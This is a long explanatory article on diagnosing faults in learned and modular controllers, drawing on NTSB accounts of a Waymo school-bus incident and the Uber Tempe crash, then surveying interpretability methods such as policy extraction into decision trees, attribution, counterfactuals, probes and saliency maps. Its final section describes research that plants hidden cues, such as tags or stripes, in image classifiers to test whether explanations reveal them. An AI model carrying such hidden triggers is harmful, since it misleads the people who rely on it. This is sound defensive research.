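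One of these incidents had a quite different history from the fault in the recall. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates accidents but does not regulate carmakers. Its *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives a preliminary account of the incident. At about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo in Austin approached a school bus from the opposite direction. The bus was picking up children, with its red lights flashing and two stop arms extended. The Waymo was the first vehicle to stop.

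The car then sent the prompt "is this a school bus with active signals?" to a remote assistant, a person who advises the cars from a distance. The assistant, in Novi, Michigan, answered "No". The car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out. Five human-driven vehicles also passed the bus during the stop, one of them following the Waymo, and nobody crashed.

An engineer would need these details to reproduce the scene. International Business Times' *Waymo's Driverless Cars Have a School Bus Problem* (2026) places the car behind the bus, so a simulation built from that report would give the car the wrong view of the signals.

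If the NTSB's preliminary account is right, the repair in November could not have prevented this incident. The car had stopped for the bus and did not move until a human assistant answered its question incorrectly. Engineers would have to find out what the assistant could see, how long they had to look, and whether the wording of the question made a mistake more likely. They would also have to find out why one wrong answer was enough to send the car past a bus whose stop arms were still out. NHTSA's December request had already covered some of these issues, including how Waymo designs the assistants' interface and who decides that a car may proceed. The NTSB has not yet determined a probable cause.

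The same visible failure can have several causes, and repairing one may leave the others untouched. When a Waymo stops for a school bus and then drives past it, an assistant may have released the car or the car may have set off unprompted, and the two failures look identical to a parent at the bus stop. Engineers have to sort such incidents by cause before they can judge a repair, because a combined total could stay the same even if the repair had eliminated one of the two problems.

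NHTSA's next step is hard to interpret for the same reason. On 6 November 2026, it opened a recall query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles. Most of the incidents it had identified occurred after Waymo said it had finished the repair, and it will now assess whether the repair was adequate and what caused the later incidents, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). A query can lead to a demand for another recall, but it is not a finding that the repair failed.

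Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had "received no citations since March" (quoted in Bot Mutiny, *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the*, 2026). It also said it would answer the regulator's questions (St-Pierre, *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions liées*, 2026).

Both statements can be true. The faulty software was in wide use for about two months before the repair, and roughly six months of the school year remained after it. If the repair had halved the rate of incidents and nothing else had changed, 60 per cent of the incidents would still have happened afterwards. NHTSA treats the total as confidential, so outsiders cannot calculate the real rates.

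Waymo's reply also has gaps. A car can pass a bus illegally without being cited, and schools close for the summer. The reply also doesn't explain why citations continued for months after the repair. Still, several months of term without a citation would be a marked improvement on the autumn of 2025. The public evidence does not establish whether the original fault remained after the repair or other causes produced all the later incidents.

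### The Uber crash in Tempe

The NTSB published a much more detailed trace after an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, on the night of 18 March 2018. The woman was pushing a bicycle across a wide road, away from any crossing. Uber's software was driving, with an operator in the driver's seat to take over in an emergency. Uber gave investigators the recorded data and a playback of what the sensors had detected, which they used to build the timeline in the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

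The software detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact, when the car was travelling at about 71 km/h, but it never classified her as a pedestrian.

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None; not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | Other | Not moving |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Not moving |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between not moving and along the next lane |
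| 2.6 | Bicycle | Not moving |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Not moving; partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The changing labels made the software's predictions much worse because it predicted movement by combining an object's earlier positions with a typical goal for its class, such as following the lane for a vehicle. Whenever the classification changed, the software discarded the earlier positions. It therefore processed a woman walking steadily across the road as a series of new objects with no earlier positions. Most of the time it treated her as stationary or as travelling along the next lane. The possible goals for pedestrians also did not include crossing the road away from a crosswalk.

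The software did not place her fully in the car's path and register an emergency until 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had programmed a one-second delay before emergency braking because it worried that false alarms would make its cars brake violently for no reason. The operator was supposed to intervene during that second, but the car gave no warning that the delay had begun.

When the delay ended, the software could not avoid the collision within its braking limits. Uber had not designed it to brake as hard as possible when braking could only reduce the force of a crash, so it sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown. The operator took the steering wheel 0.02 seconds before the car hit the woman at 63 km/h.

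A rough calculation from the recorded speeds shows that the late prediction mattered most. At 2.6 seconds before impact, the car was about 50 metres away. A correct prediction then would have let it stop in about 42 metres, even though Uber's design limited braking to 7 metres per second squared and allowed it to build up by only 5 metres per second squared each second. By 1.4 seconds later, the car was only about 22 metres away and would have had to brake immediately at more than 8 metres per second squared to stop in time. Removing the one-second delay could not have prevented the car from reaching the woman's path, although slowing sooner might have given her time to walk clear.

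Uber later reran the crash in simulation with software from September 2018. According to the company, the new version recognised the woman as a pedestrian 88 metres away, predicted that she would cross, and began braking more than four seconds before the original moment of impact, which would have prevented the crash. But the new version changed both classification and prediction, so the simulation shows that the combined changes worked but not which one was necessary. A replay that changed only how the software discarded earlier positions would have tested that fault better.

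Another simulation suggests that a company can sometimes prevent a crash without diagnosing its controller. The Volvo that Uber had converted came with its own emergency braking, which switched off whenever Uber's software was driving. Volvo simulated the crash with this system on, with 20 variations of the woman's speed and direction. The car avoided her in 17 of them and hit her at less than 16 km/h in the other three. The simulation assumed the sensors worked perfectly, so these results are probably somewhat optimistic. After the crash, Uber kept the Volvo system on as a backup, but it also changed its own software to retain earlier positions.

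The NTSB found that the probable cause was the operator's failure to monitor the road because her phone distracted her throughout the trip. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment and weak supervision of operators among the contributing factors. This finding is compatible with the software trace, because an attentive operator could probably have prevented the crash even with the fault present. But a company that acted only on the probable cause would hire better operators or watch them more closely, and its software would keep discarding information about people crossing the road.

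The crash also bears on the argument that testing alone is enough, because road testing gave Uber plenty of chances to observe the problem but did not lead the company to fix it in time. Uber's cars had driven that route about 50,000 times, and operators told investigators that they routinely met pedestrians crossing outside crosswalks. The software reported no sensor or system failure during the fatal trip because it was working as Uber had designed it. With hindsight, anyone who read the rule for discarding earlier positions could have asked what would happen to a person whom the software kept reclassifying.

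### Modular software and single networks

Investigators could follow the Tempe crash step by step because Uber's software recorded a classification, a predicted path and a plan at each moment. A person can compare each of these with what was on the road. The classification went wrong first, the prediction made the error worse, and the planner acted on that prediction.

An end-to-end network need not produce any of these intermediate results. Its log might contain the camera images, the braking command and many internal numbers. Investigators would know that the car had failed to brake, but not whether the network had missed the woman, misjudged where she was going or given too little weight to avoiding her. Each of these faults would call for a different repair.

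Engineers could still experiment on such a network by removing the bicycle from the simulated scene, or moving the woman to a crosswalk, and seeing whether the car braked. Researchers also have methods for reading a network's internal activity. But the two-by-two replay would be much harder, because a single network may have no separate yielding feature to switch off. Engineers could retrain it on different data, but they would no longer be changing one thing at a time, because the training might also change its behaviour in many other situations.

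Some faults are hard to find even when software is divided into modules. The Waymo fault lay in how two parts worked together, so engineers could have checked each part against its own specification and found no fault in either. Zheng and colleagues describe a similar difficulty with safety filters, which replace a neural network's command with the nearest safe command. The filter does not account for the long-term effects of its correction, so it is hard to predict how well the whole car will drive with the filter.

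A module's inner workings can also be opaque. For example, the localisation module works out where a car is by comparing laser scans with a map. A common older method keeps many explicit guesses at the car's position, so engineers can see how spread out they are and adjust the method by hand. Learned versions can be faster and more accurate, but engineers usually cannot tune them after training.

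Zheng and colleagues built a network that estimates a car's position from a scan and can also predict the scan from a position. If the car gets lost, engineers can use the predicted scans to reconstruct part of the map and compare it with the original. A poor match suggests where to collect more training data. This method diagnoses one learned module, and it is possible because people can check both the module's input and its output.

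Developers of end-to-end systems can recover some of this advantage by training the network to output predicted paths alongside its driving commands. Investigators could then compare those paths with the video. But the network's braking command might not depend on the predicted path, even when that path is sensible, so engineers would have to change the prediction inside the network and check whether the braking changes with it.

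## Putting a learned controller into a form people can read

An engineer has to convert a neural network's policy into another form to read it, and every form leaves something out. The main forms suit different controllers and different questions.

| Form | What it shows | When to use it |
|---|---|---|
| Plot of actions | The policy across two inputs | The controller has only a few inputs |
| Decision tree | A copy of the whole policy as yes-or-no questions | The inputs have clear meanings, such as speed or distance |
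| Feature attribution | How much each input contributed to one action | The engineer needs to know which inputs to investigate |
| Counterfactual search | The smallest change that alters one action | Each input takes a limited number of values |
| Internal features | What the network represents before it acts | The inputs are images and the engineer can see inside the network |

### Plotting the policy

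For the car approaching a ladder, an engineer can plot speed against distance to the ladder and colour each point by whether the controller brakes. A sensible policy produces two areas separated by a smooth boundary, which lies further from the ladder at higher speeds. A patch of the wrong colour is easy to spot and suggests a fault.

A plot of a policy can stay readable with a few variables beyond the two on its axes. *STACHE* (Elashkin and Grumberg, 2025) plots the policy of a simulated taxi that collects and delivers a passenger on a small grid. The grid provides the two axes, and each combination of passenger location and destination has its own panel. Five possible locations and four destinations make 20 panels, which a person can still look through.

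The number of panels grows exponentially with the number of variables. If every variable beyond the first two has ten settings, a policy with seven variables needs 100,000 panels, and one with 17 needs a quadrillion. Engineers therefore fix most variables at typical values and look at a few panels. If they fixed the neighbouring car's brake lights as "on", the ladder plot would not show the brake-light fault, which appears only in a panel with the lights off.

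### Copying the network into a decision tree

A decision tree applies a series of yes-or-no tests to the inputs, such as "is the object closer than 30 metres?", to choose an action. The obvious way to make one is to record the network's decisions and train a tree to predict them. But each action affects the next inputs, so errors can build up and take the tree into states the network never visited, where it has no examples to follow. Ordinary training also treats all mistakes alike, although some matter far more than others.

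VIPER, an algorithm that Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018) introduced in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, addresses both problems. It uses two standard quantities from reinforcement learning. V(s) is the total future reward to expect from state s if the network chooses every action. Q(s, a) is the total to expect if the controller takes action a now and the network chooses every action after that. If R(s) is the reward in state s, π(s) is the network's action and P(s, a, s′) is the probability that action a leads from s to s′, then:

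V(s) = R(s) + Σ P(s, π(s), s′) V(s′)

Q(s, a) = R(s) + Σ P(s, a, s′) V(s′)

Both sums run over all possible next states s′. The difference V(s) − Q(s, a) is the cost of taking action a once and then handing control back to the network. VIPER uses it as follows:

1. Run the network and record the states it visits.
2. Label each state with the action the network chooses there.
3. Weight each state by V(s) minus the lowest Q(s, a), which is the cost of the worst available action.
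4. Draw a training set in which states appear in proportion to their weights, and train a decision tree on it.
5. Let the tree control the system, label the states it reaches with the network's actions, and add them to the data.
6. Repeat from step 3, and finally keep the tree that does best in validation.

Suppose a controller has two actions and four equally likely states, and the network always chooses the better action. In three of the states, the penalty for the wrong action is 0.1, where it might mean braking slightly early on a clear road. In the fourth, the penalty is 9, because the wrong action means failing to brake for a ladder.

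| State | Cost of the wrong action | Share of the weighted training set | Tree A | Tree B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 1.1% | Wrong | Right |
| 2 | 0.1 | 1.1% | Right | Right |
| 3 | 0.1 | 1.1% | Right | Right |
| 4 | 9 | 96.8% | Right | Wrong |
| Average loss | | | 0.025 | 2.25 |

Both trees match the network in 75 per cent of states. Tree A's average loss is 0.1 ÷ 4 = 0.025, while tree B's is 9 ÷ 4 = 2.25, 90 times as large. A training method that only counts mismatches scores them equally. With VIPER's weights, tree B is wrong on about 97 per cent of the training examples and tree A on about 1 per cent, so training strongly favours tree A.

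With only two actions, a state's weight equals the reward lost by choosing the wrong one. With more actions, it equals the reward lost by choosing the worst one, so VIPER may give too much weight to a state where the tree's actual mistake would lose little. Bastani and colleagues also prove that the average loss, measured over the states the tree itself visits and multiplied by the number of steps, equals the total reward lost by using the tree instead of the network. If tree B kept meeting the four states equally often, it would lose 225 points in 100 steps.

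The weights make the trees much smaller. In the video game Pong, with seven variables describing the ball and paddle, VIPER needed 769 nodes (questions and endpoints) for a perfect score, while an older method without the weights needed 7,967. *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) argues that VIPER's trees still do not achieve the best balance of size and performance.

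Even 769 nodes are too many to take in at once. An engineer can trace any single decision through at most 16 questions, but could not describe the whole policy from memory. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) criticizes VIPER for this, arguing that software can always list the rules behind an action, but people cannot work through a deep tree themselves.

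### What formal checks of the trees found

Software can check a tree against every state in a given range, whereas a test covers only the states it visits. Bastani and colleagues did this for a simplified Pong in which a ball bounces off three walls and the controller moves a paddle along the fourth side. VIPER produced a 31-node tree that averaged the maximum score over 50 games. The researchers then used a solver, a program that searches for values satisfying a set of formulas, to look for a starting state from which the tree would lose.

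The solver found that when the ball starts near the edge of the screen, the paddle moves back and forth and may miss it. Either adding a rule at the top of the tree or making the paddle slightly longer fixed the problem. After each repair, the solver proved that the controller never loses this version of the game. Each check took about five seconds.

The tree had perfect scores but lost from a particular starting position. The original network did not lose from that position, so copying the network had introduced the fault. An engineer who used the tree to diagnose the network would have looked for a defect that did not exist. The researchers could not rule out other faults in the network. A proof about an extracted tree is most useful when the tree replaces the network.

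The researchers also checked trees that balance a pole on a moving cart. A tree with just three nodes earned the maximum reward, and the solver proved that it would keep the pole up for the first ten time steps, though only with simplified equations of motion. In a related task, both the network and its tree earned the maximum reward because they kept the pole up, but they were not stable: they did not reliably bring the cart and pole to rest. To get a tree they could prove stable, the researchers had to copy a conventional controller instead of the network.

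Trees were also faster to check. For five states in Pong, the researchers calculated how far the inputs could change before the action did. This took under three seconds per state for the tree. A tool for checking neural networks took 12 to 649 seconds on four of the states and had not finished the fifth after an hour. Those times are from 2018, so they are weak evidence of how today's tools compare.

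### Two uses on engineering systems

In *Interpreting Deep Learning-Based Networking Systems*, Meng, Wang and colleagues (2019) applied VIPER's method to controllers of internet traffic. Their software, Metis, copied two neural networks, Pensieve and AuTO. Pensieve chooses the bitrate, and therefore the picture quality, of each few seconds of an online video, while AuTO schedules data flows in a data centre.

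Pensieve's tree could have up to about 1,000 endpoints. Cutting it to 200 reduced the viewing-quality score by less than 0.6 per cent compared with the neural network. AuTO's tree performed within 2 per cent of its neural network and made decisions about 27 times faster. Speed alone can be a reason to use the tree, since many data flows end before the neural network produces a decision.

Reading the tree also helped the researchers improve the network. The first questions in Pensieve's tree concerned the bitrate of the previous piece of video, so the researchers gave that input a more direct connection to the output and retrained the network, which raised average quality by 5.1 per cent.

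The researchers also examined a fault in Pensieve, which could choose from six bitrates but hardly ever used two of the middle ones. On a steady connection of 3,000 kilobits per second, it should always have chosen 2,850. It did so 0.4 per cent of the time and otherwise switched between 1,850 and 4,300.

Earlier researchers had already reported this fault, and anyone could find it by counting how often Pensieve chose each bitrate, so finding it in the tree is weak evidence that readable trees reveal what testing misses. The tree was more useful for the repair. Retraining the network could have taken days and might not have worked. Meng and colleagues instead repeated examples of the neglected bitrates until each made up about 1 per cent of the tree's training data. Converting a network to a tree takes less than 40 seconds, and the new tree did about 1 per cent better than the original network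 on average.

Decision trees do not suit every network. Meng and colleagues warn that a tree given only the current inputs cannot faithfully copy a network with memory. For RouteNet, which plans routes for all traffic at once, they instead scored how critical each link was to each route. When an operator had to move traffic off its route, these scores correctly indicated the faster of two alternative routes in 72 per cent of 750 comparisons.

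dtControl, a tool that Ashok, Jackermeier and colleagues (2020) describe in *dtControl*, starts from a different kind of controller. Engineers can give software a mathematical model of a system and a safety requirement, and have it calculate which actions are safe in each state. The resulting controller comes with a proof but takes the form of an enormous table. dtControl converts the table into a tree.

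One table controlled the temperature of ten rooms with heaters in only two of them. It covered 26,244 states, and a standard method turned it into a decision tree with 8,648 questions. The table often allowed several safe actions in the same state. At each branch, the tool dtControl picks the allowed action most common among the remaining states, so that large groups of states can share one action. This left a tree with three questions, all about the temperatures in two rooms, so the building needed two temperature sensors instead of ten.

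The results varied widely between systems:

| Controller | States in the table | Endpoints with the standard method | Endpoints in the smallest tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | 295,615 | 494 | 2 |
| Ten-room heating | 26,244 | 8,649 | 4 |
| Road traffic | 16,639,662 | 6,287 | 80 |
| Truck with trailer | 1,386,211 | 169,195 | 12,611 |
| Aircraft | 2,135,056 | 456,929 | 407,523 |

The aircraft controller allowed only one action in each state, so dtControl could not simplify the tree by choosing among actions. The resulting tree is hardly more readable than the table.

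The cruise-control tree contained a single test, and reading it revealed that the car slowed down when the car in front was far away. The mathematical model did not describe the system its designers had intended. The formal proof showed only that the controller was correct for that model, so it could not have exposed the error. A simulated drive behind a distant car might also have revealed it.

*dtControl 2.0* (2021) explains why such a tree is more trustworthy than one copied from a network. The tree reproduces the table exactly, or keeps only some of its safe actions, and does not extrapolate to unseen states. Any fault in the tree was therefore already in the table or its model. VIPER and Metis produce approximate copies, so their trees may have faults that the original network did not.

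### Explaining a single decision

Engineers often need to explain only one odd action, so they don't have to convert the whole policy into a readable form. Feature attribution divides the credit for that action among the inputs. A common method uses Shapley values, which economists devised to share the proceeds of joint work. An input's Shapley value is the average change in the controller's output when that input is added, taken over every possible order of adding the inputs one at a time.

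Suppose the engineer reruns the ladder scene with and without the ladder, and with the neighbouring car's brake lights on and off. The controller brakes this hard, in metres per second squared:

| | Brake lights off | Brake lights on |
|---|---|---|
| No ladder | 0 | 3.0 |
| Ladder | 0.5 | 4.5 |

There are two possible orders, so each gets a weight of one half:

Ladder: ½ × (0.5 − 0) + ½ × (4.5 − 3.0) = 1.0

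Brake lights: ½ × (3.0 − 0) + ½ × (4.5 − 0.5) = 3.5

The values add up to 4.5. The brake lights get more than three-quarters of the credit, which gives the engineer a reason to investigate them. For the crash at night, the figure that matters is how hard the car would brake for a ladder on an empty road, which is 0.5. The ladder's Shapley value is higher, at 1.0, because the two inputs together produce 1.0 more braking than the sum of their separate effects, and the Shapley method splits this extra braking equally between them.

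An engineer also has to decide what it means to leave an input out. Removing a ladder from a simulation is easy, but a car always has some speed, so the engineer must compare it with a reference speed, and a different reference gives different values. The number of runs needed grows from four for two inputs to about a million for 20, so practical tools approximate the values. The engineer needs separate tests to check whether the result is faithful to the network.

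*TalkToAgent* (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2025) applies one of these approximations to a learned controller that pumps water between four tanks. An operator asks a question in ordinary language, and a language model selects a tool to answer it. One tool estimates how much each water level contributed to the pump setting. Another splits Q(s, a) by objective and by time, so the operator can see whether the controller is accepting a worse level in one tank now for a better result later. The system selected the right tool for 96.7 per cent of questions. This measures how well it interpreted the questions, and the explanations could still be wrong.

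STACHE describes what would have to change for the controller to act differently. It measures the distance between two states by adding up the differences in their numerical variables and counting one for each other variable that differs, such as the passenger's destination. It then searches outwards from the current state, one unit at a time, and asks the policy for its action in each state it reaches. The search produces two results:

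- The minimal counterfactuals are the nearest states in which the policy chooses a different action.
- The region of unchanged action contains every state that the search can reach without the action changing along the way.

In the ladder scene, switching off the neighbour's brake lights is a change of one unit. If that change alone stopped the car from braking, it would be a minimal counterfactual and would directly reveal the fault. As with testing in simulation, this works only if somebody thought to include the brake lights.

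Elashkin and Grumberg tested the method on policies for the simulated taxi at different stages of training. When the taxi had reached its passenger, the fully trained policy chose "pick up", and the region contained only three states, which differed in the passenger's destination. Moving either the taxi or the passenger changed the action, as it should. When the taxi was driving towards a passenger, the trained policy chose "south" across a region of 125 states. A half-trained policy wrongly chose "north", and any small change to the state altered its choice.

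The size of a region does not measure quality by itself. A taxi should pick up a passenger only in very specific circumstances, while a good driving decision should stay the same despite many irrelevant changes, so the engineer has to know which changes should affect a decision. In another simulated world, the method found a position from which moving the agent by one square made it abandon its route, a weakness that its average reward did not show.

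STACHE queries the policy itself rather than a copy, so its account of the policy's choices is exact. It does not show what inside the network produced those choices, and it may include states that could never occur. The exact search also becomes slow when regions are very large.

An engineer may not know which decisions to examine. In *Ranking Policy Decisions*, Pouget, Chockler and colleagues (2020) replaced some of a policy's choices with a default, such as repeating the previous action, and ranked states by how strongly replacing the choice there was associated with failure. In many tasks, the policy did about as well when it chose its own actions in only the top-ranked 10 per cent of states and used the default elsewhere. When the task was balancing a pole on a cart, the important decisions came when the pole was close to falling, even though it spent most of its time near the centre.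 Two later methods, EDGE and StateMask, are also designed to find the decisive moments in a run.

### Looking inside the network

When a controller works from camera images, a decision tree that tests the brightness of individual pixels doesn't help people understand it. Engineers can instead study the network's activations, the numbers it computes between input and output. They often train a probe, a simple formula that predicts some fact from the activations. A successful probe shows only that the activations contain the information, so researchers also change the activations to see whether the controller's behaviour changes.

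Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, studied a network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets. The network had not been programmed to plan. The researchers trained a probe to predict, for each square of the board, whether the network would later push a box off that square, and in which direction. Together, the predictions formed routes from boxes to targets. The routes became more accurate when the researchers made the network wait before its first move, as one would expect if it was using the time to plan.

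They then built levels with a short route and a long one, and altered the activations to favour the long route. The network took the long route in 90 to 99 per cent of attempts, depending on which layer they altered. When they altered the planned route of a box, the network followed the new route in 56 to 81 per cent of attempts. Random changes of similar size worked at most about a third of the time on average.

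This result is relevant to the problem investigators face with end-to-end driving networks, because it shows that a network may contain a plan that people can read before the network acts, and that researchers can test whether the plan affects the action. But city traffic is far more complex than a Sokoban board with 64 squares, and researchers don't have as good an idea in advance of what a plan for driving through it would look like.

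Many of the newest robot arms run on vision-language-action policies, large networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026) investigated a known weakness of these policies in *Not All Features Are Created Equal*. One policy could put a can of soup into a basket, but when the researchers moved the basket five centimetres, the policy dropped the soup on the floor. It might have been aiming for the basket and missing, or repeating a movement to where the basket used to be.

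Researchers tested what a policy's activations represented by recording them during one task and inserting them while the robot faced a different scene and instruction. If the activations represented an object, the arm should have gone to that object in the new scene. With a policy called π0.5, the arm instead followed the path from the recorded task in 99.6 per cent of 1,968 simulated attempts. On a real arm, the researchers also moved the object 10 to 15 centimetres from its recorded position. In all 50 trials the arm went to the old position, where it closed on empty air or picked up the wrong block.

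The explanation suggests that training with objects in more varied positions could fix the fault. It does not apply equally to every policy, since another policy, SmolVLA, followed the old path only 52.1 per cent of the time. The researchers also inserted the recordings in late layers, close to where the network produces movements. The experiment is therefore better evidence that those layers store fixed positions than that the network doesn't represent the object anywhere.

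Researchers can use a sparse autoencoder to look for meaningful patterns in a controller's activations without specifying them in advance, as they must with a probe. The autoencoder is a second network trained to rebuild each set of activations from a large dictionary of patterns, with a penalty for using many at once. Ideally, each pattern, or feature, corresponds to one thing, such as "the gripper is about to close".

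In *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features*, Ahmed, Nag and colleagues (2026) used this method to look for the causes of robot failures. If a gripper closes just short of a bowl, someone watching cannot tell whether the policy misjudged the bowl's position or started closing the gripper too early. Closing too early is the more likely explanation if the feature for "about to close" is on while the feature for "near the bowl" is off.

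The researchers kept a feature's name only if it was right at least 90 per cent of the time on new attempts. They then forced features on to see what the robot did. In a policy called OpenVLA, 12 of 14 features produced the movement they were named for. In π0.5, forcing a feature on moved the arm along the right line but in the opposite direction, so a correct name does not always predict the effect of changing a feature.

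The named features were good at detecting failures. In simulation with π0.5, an alarm that used only these features caught 99 per cent of failures and went off in 3 per cent of successful attempts. An alarm that used all the activations caught 95 per cent and had twice as many false alarms. The method was much worse at identifying the type of failure. Its written diagnosis was right for only 15 of 48 OpenVLA failures, and for 3 of 8 failures in tests with a real robot and a stove. An engineer could use the method today to decide which attempts to review, but its diagnoses are not reliable enough for choosing a repair.

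Researchers also disagree about how general these features are. Ahmed and colleagues report that an earlier study classed at most one in ten as general and most of the rest as memorised from a few scenes. They attribute this to that study averaging the activations from each camera frame. Grant and colleagues found independent signs that averaging loses information. When they replaced π0.5's activations with a version rebuilt from averages, its success rate fell from 89.9 to 3.3 per cent.

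### Readable from the start or explained afterwards

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argued in 2019 that people should use readable models for high-stakes decisions instead of trying to explain opaque ones. An explanation that always agreed with the model could replace it, so a simpler explanation must be wrong somewhere, and users may not know where. The extracted Pong tree is an example, since it lost from a position where the network did not. Rudin also rejected the assumption that readable models perform worse, at least when their inputs are meaningful quantities.

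The main difficulty for controllers is training. Bastani and colleagues compared VIPER with a method that trains a tree directly by reinforcement learning. On the pole-balancing task, the direct method reached a reward of 104 out of 200 after 200,000 practice runs, while VIPER's trees reached the full 200. Meng and colleagues also consider direct training harder, and hypothesize that this is because trees are poorly suited to the small, continual adjustments by which networks learn.

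Researchers still train readable policies directly. Saulières lists 54 studies of policies that are readable by design and 34 that train a readable copy. Those numbers reflect research effort, and some of the 54 studies aimed mainly at better performance. Among decision trees, copies are more common, with 17 studies against 10 for direct training.

An engineer can avoid much of the dispute by copying the network into a tree and using the tree as the controller. It then doesn't matter whether the tree is faithful to the network, because anyone who reads the tree is reading the rules that choose the actions. Rudin's objection applies when the network stays in control and the tree only explains it. If the loss in performance is acceptable, the engineer should therefore usually deploy the tree.

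The size of that loss depends on the task. It was zero for pole balancing with a three-node tree, and under 2 per cent for the two traffic controllers. For a simulated running robot, VIPER's tree scored about 4 per cent less than the network but needed 9,757 nodes, so the engineers would have lost performance and still not had a policy they could read. These measurements are several years old. *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs* (2025) makes a broader comparison of simple formulas, trees and very small networks, on tasks with between 2 and 452 inputs. It reports the trade-off for each task separately, which is more useful to an engineer than an average. *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning* (2026) extracts trees and then removes branches, repeating the same benchmark to see which ones the policy needs.

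The evidence is thinnest for controllers that work from cameras. VIPER's Pong tree received the positions and speeds of the ball and paddle rather than the screen image. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* notes that recent work on readable policies for games likewise assumes that a separate neural network has already identified the objects. If a car used a readable tree to decide when to brake, an engineer would notice at once if the tree relied on other cars' brake lights. But if the network that identifies objects missed the ladder, the car would hit the ladder even though the engineer could find no fault in the tree.

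## Checking that an explanation is true and useful

If engineers keep a neural network as the controller instead of replacing it with a readable decision tree, they have to check that any explanation of the network is faithful and that it helps people do a task, such as finding a fault.

An explanation can pass one of these checks and fail the other. A list of the 4,000 numbers inside a network that pushed it towards braking might be faithful, but no engineer could act on it. The explanation "the car brakes for ladders" is false for the car with the brake-light fault, but a passenger who believed it would often predict the car's behaviour correctly in busy traffic.

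### Changing the supposed cause

The basic test of faithfulness is to change the supposed cause, keep everything else the same, and see whether the action changes. When the engineer did this with the ladder scene, switching off the neighbour's brake lights reduced the braking far more than removing the ladder did, so the lights are the better explanation. This is a form of black-box testing because it doesn't require looking inside the network.

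Removing one possible cause at a time can mislead, as with the obstacles in Yaacov and colleagues' simulated crash. If either of two causes is enough to make the car brake, it will still brake when only one is removed, so the engineer has to remove both.

As with any replay, the first action after the change is the clearest evidence, because later actions also depend on the car's new position. The altered scene must also be one the controller could plausibly encounter. If the engineer erases the ladder from the camera images but leaves its shadow, the network may react to the shadow or to how unusual the image is.

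### Heat maps for game-playing policies

A saliency map is a heat map laid over an image, brightest where a change to the pixels would most affect the network's output. Researchers often used these maps to explain policies trained to play video games. Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, reviewed 90 papers and found 46 claims that relied on saliency maps to explain such policies. Only three came with any further experimental evidence.

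They then tested three explanations by altering the games. In Breakout, the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock bricks out of a wall, and a gap lets the ball reach the top rows. The map was bright around the gap, which fitted a popular explanation that the policy had learned to aim there. If so, the bright patch should have followed the gap when the researchers shifted the bricks sideways. Instead, it faded when the bricks moved left and grew stronger when they moved right. Moving the ball and paddle left too did not restore the original pattern. The brightness depended on where the gap was on the screen, so it was poor evidence that the policy was aiming at gaps in general.

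The second game was Amidar, a maze game similar to Pac-Man. On the map, the displayed score was often as bright as the player's figure. The researchers froze the score, made it count down, reset it at intervals or replaced it with random numbers. These changes made the policy play worse to varying degrees, so the score did affect its play, as the map suggested. But the score stayed about equally bright whether the policy was playing well or badly, so the map could not show how the policy was using it.

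The third explanation was that the policy had learned to watch for nearby enemies, because enemies seemed to viewers to brighten as they approached. Measurements over 1,000 frames showed almost no relationship between an enemy's distance and its brightness, and moving the enemies closer barely changed their brightness.

Atrey and colleagues concluded that saliency maps are useful for suggesting explanations, which researchers then have to test. Their results show how easily people can read a purpose into a bright patch on a map. They tested one kind of network on two games, so the results do not show that every such map misleads.

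### Planted faults in image classifiers

Researchers seldom know the cause of a network's behaviour, so it is hard to judge whether an explanation is correct. They can avoid this problem by introducing a fault themselves. In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) trained a network to tell birds from dogs on pictures where every bird had sky behind it and every dog had bamboo forest. The network learned to recognise the backgrounds, and it sorted pictures of empty sky and empty forest with 97 per cent accuracy.

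The attribution methods the researchers tested generally highlighted the background, as they should have. They did badly with a different planted fault, wrong labels on a tenth of the training pictures. A picture's heat map looked much the same whether its label was right or wrong.

The researchers also asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a company selling software that recognises animals. They saw pictures, the software's answers and the heat maps, and rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend the product. When the software relied on backgrounds, the median rating was 2 or 3, depending on the type of map, compared with 3 or 4 for sound software. Many participants noticed that the maps highlighted the wrong part of the picture, but they did not firmly reject the software. They did reject software trained on wrong labels, but mostly because its answers were visibly wrong,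 which black-box testing would have shown without heat maps.

Finding a hidden vulnerability usually means searching for a cue that nobody has thought of, which these participants did not have to do. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) studied that harder case. They trained networks on X-rays and dog photographs after adding a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background to one class of picture. They counted a network as faulty if adding the same cue to other pictures switched its answer to that class more than 85 per cent of the time.

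When the researchers knew what the cue was, they could use attributions to detect the tag and the stripes, but attributions worked less well for the blur. When they examined only ordinary pictures without the cue, they could not reliably tell a faulty network from a sound one with any of the methods. Attributions could also suggest that a sound network relied on a cue it did not use.

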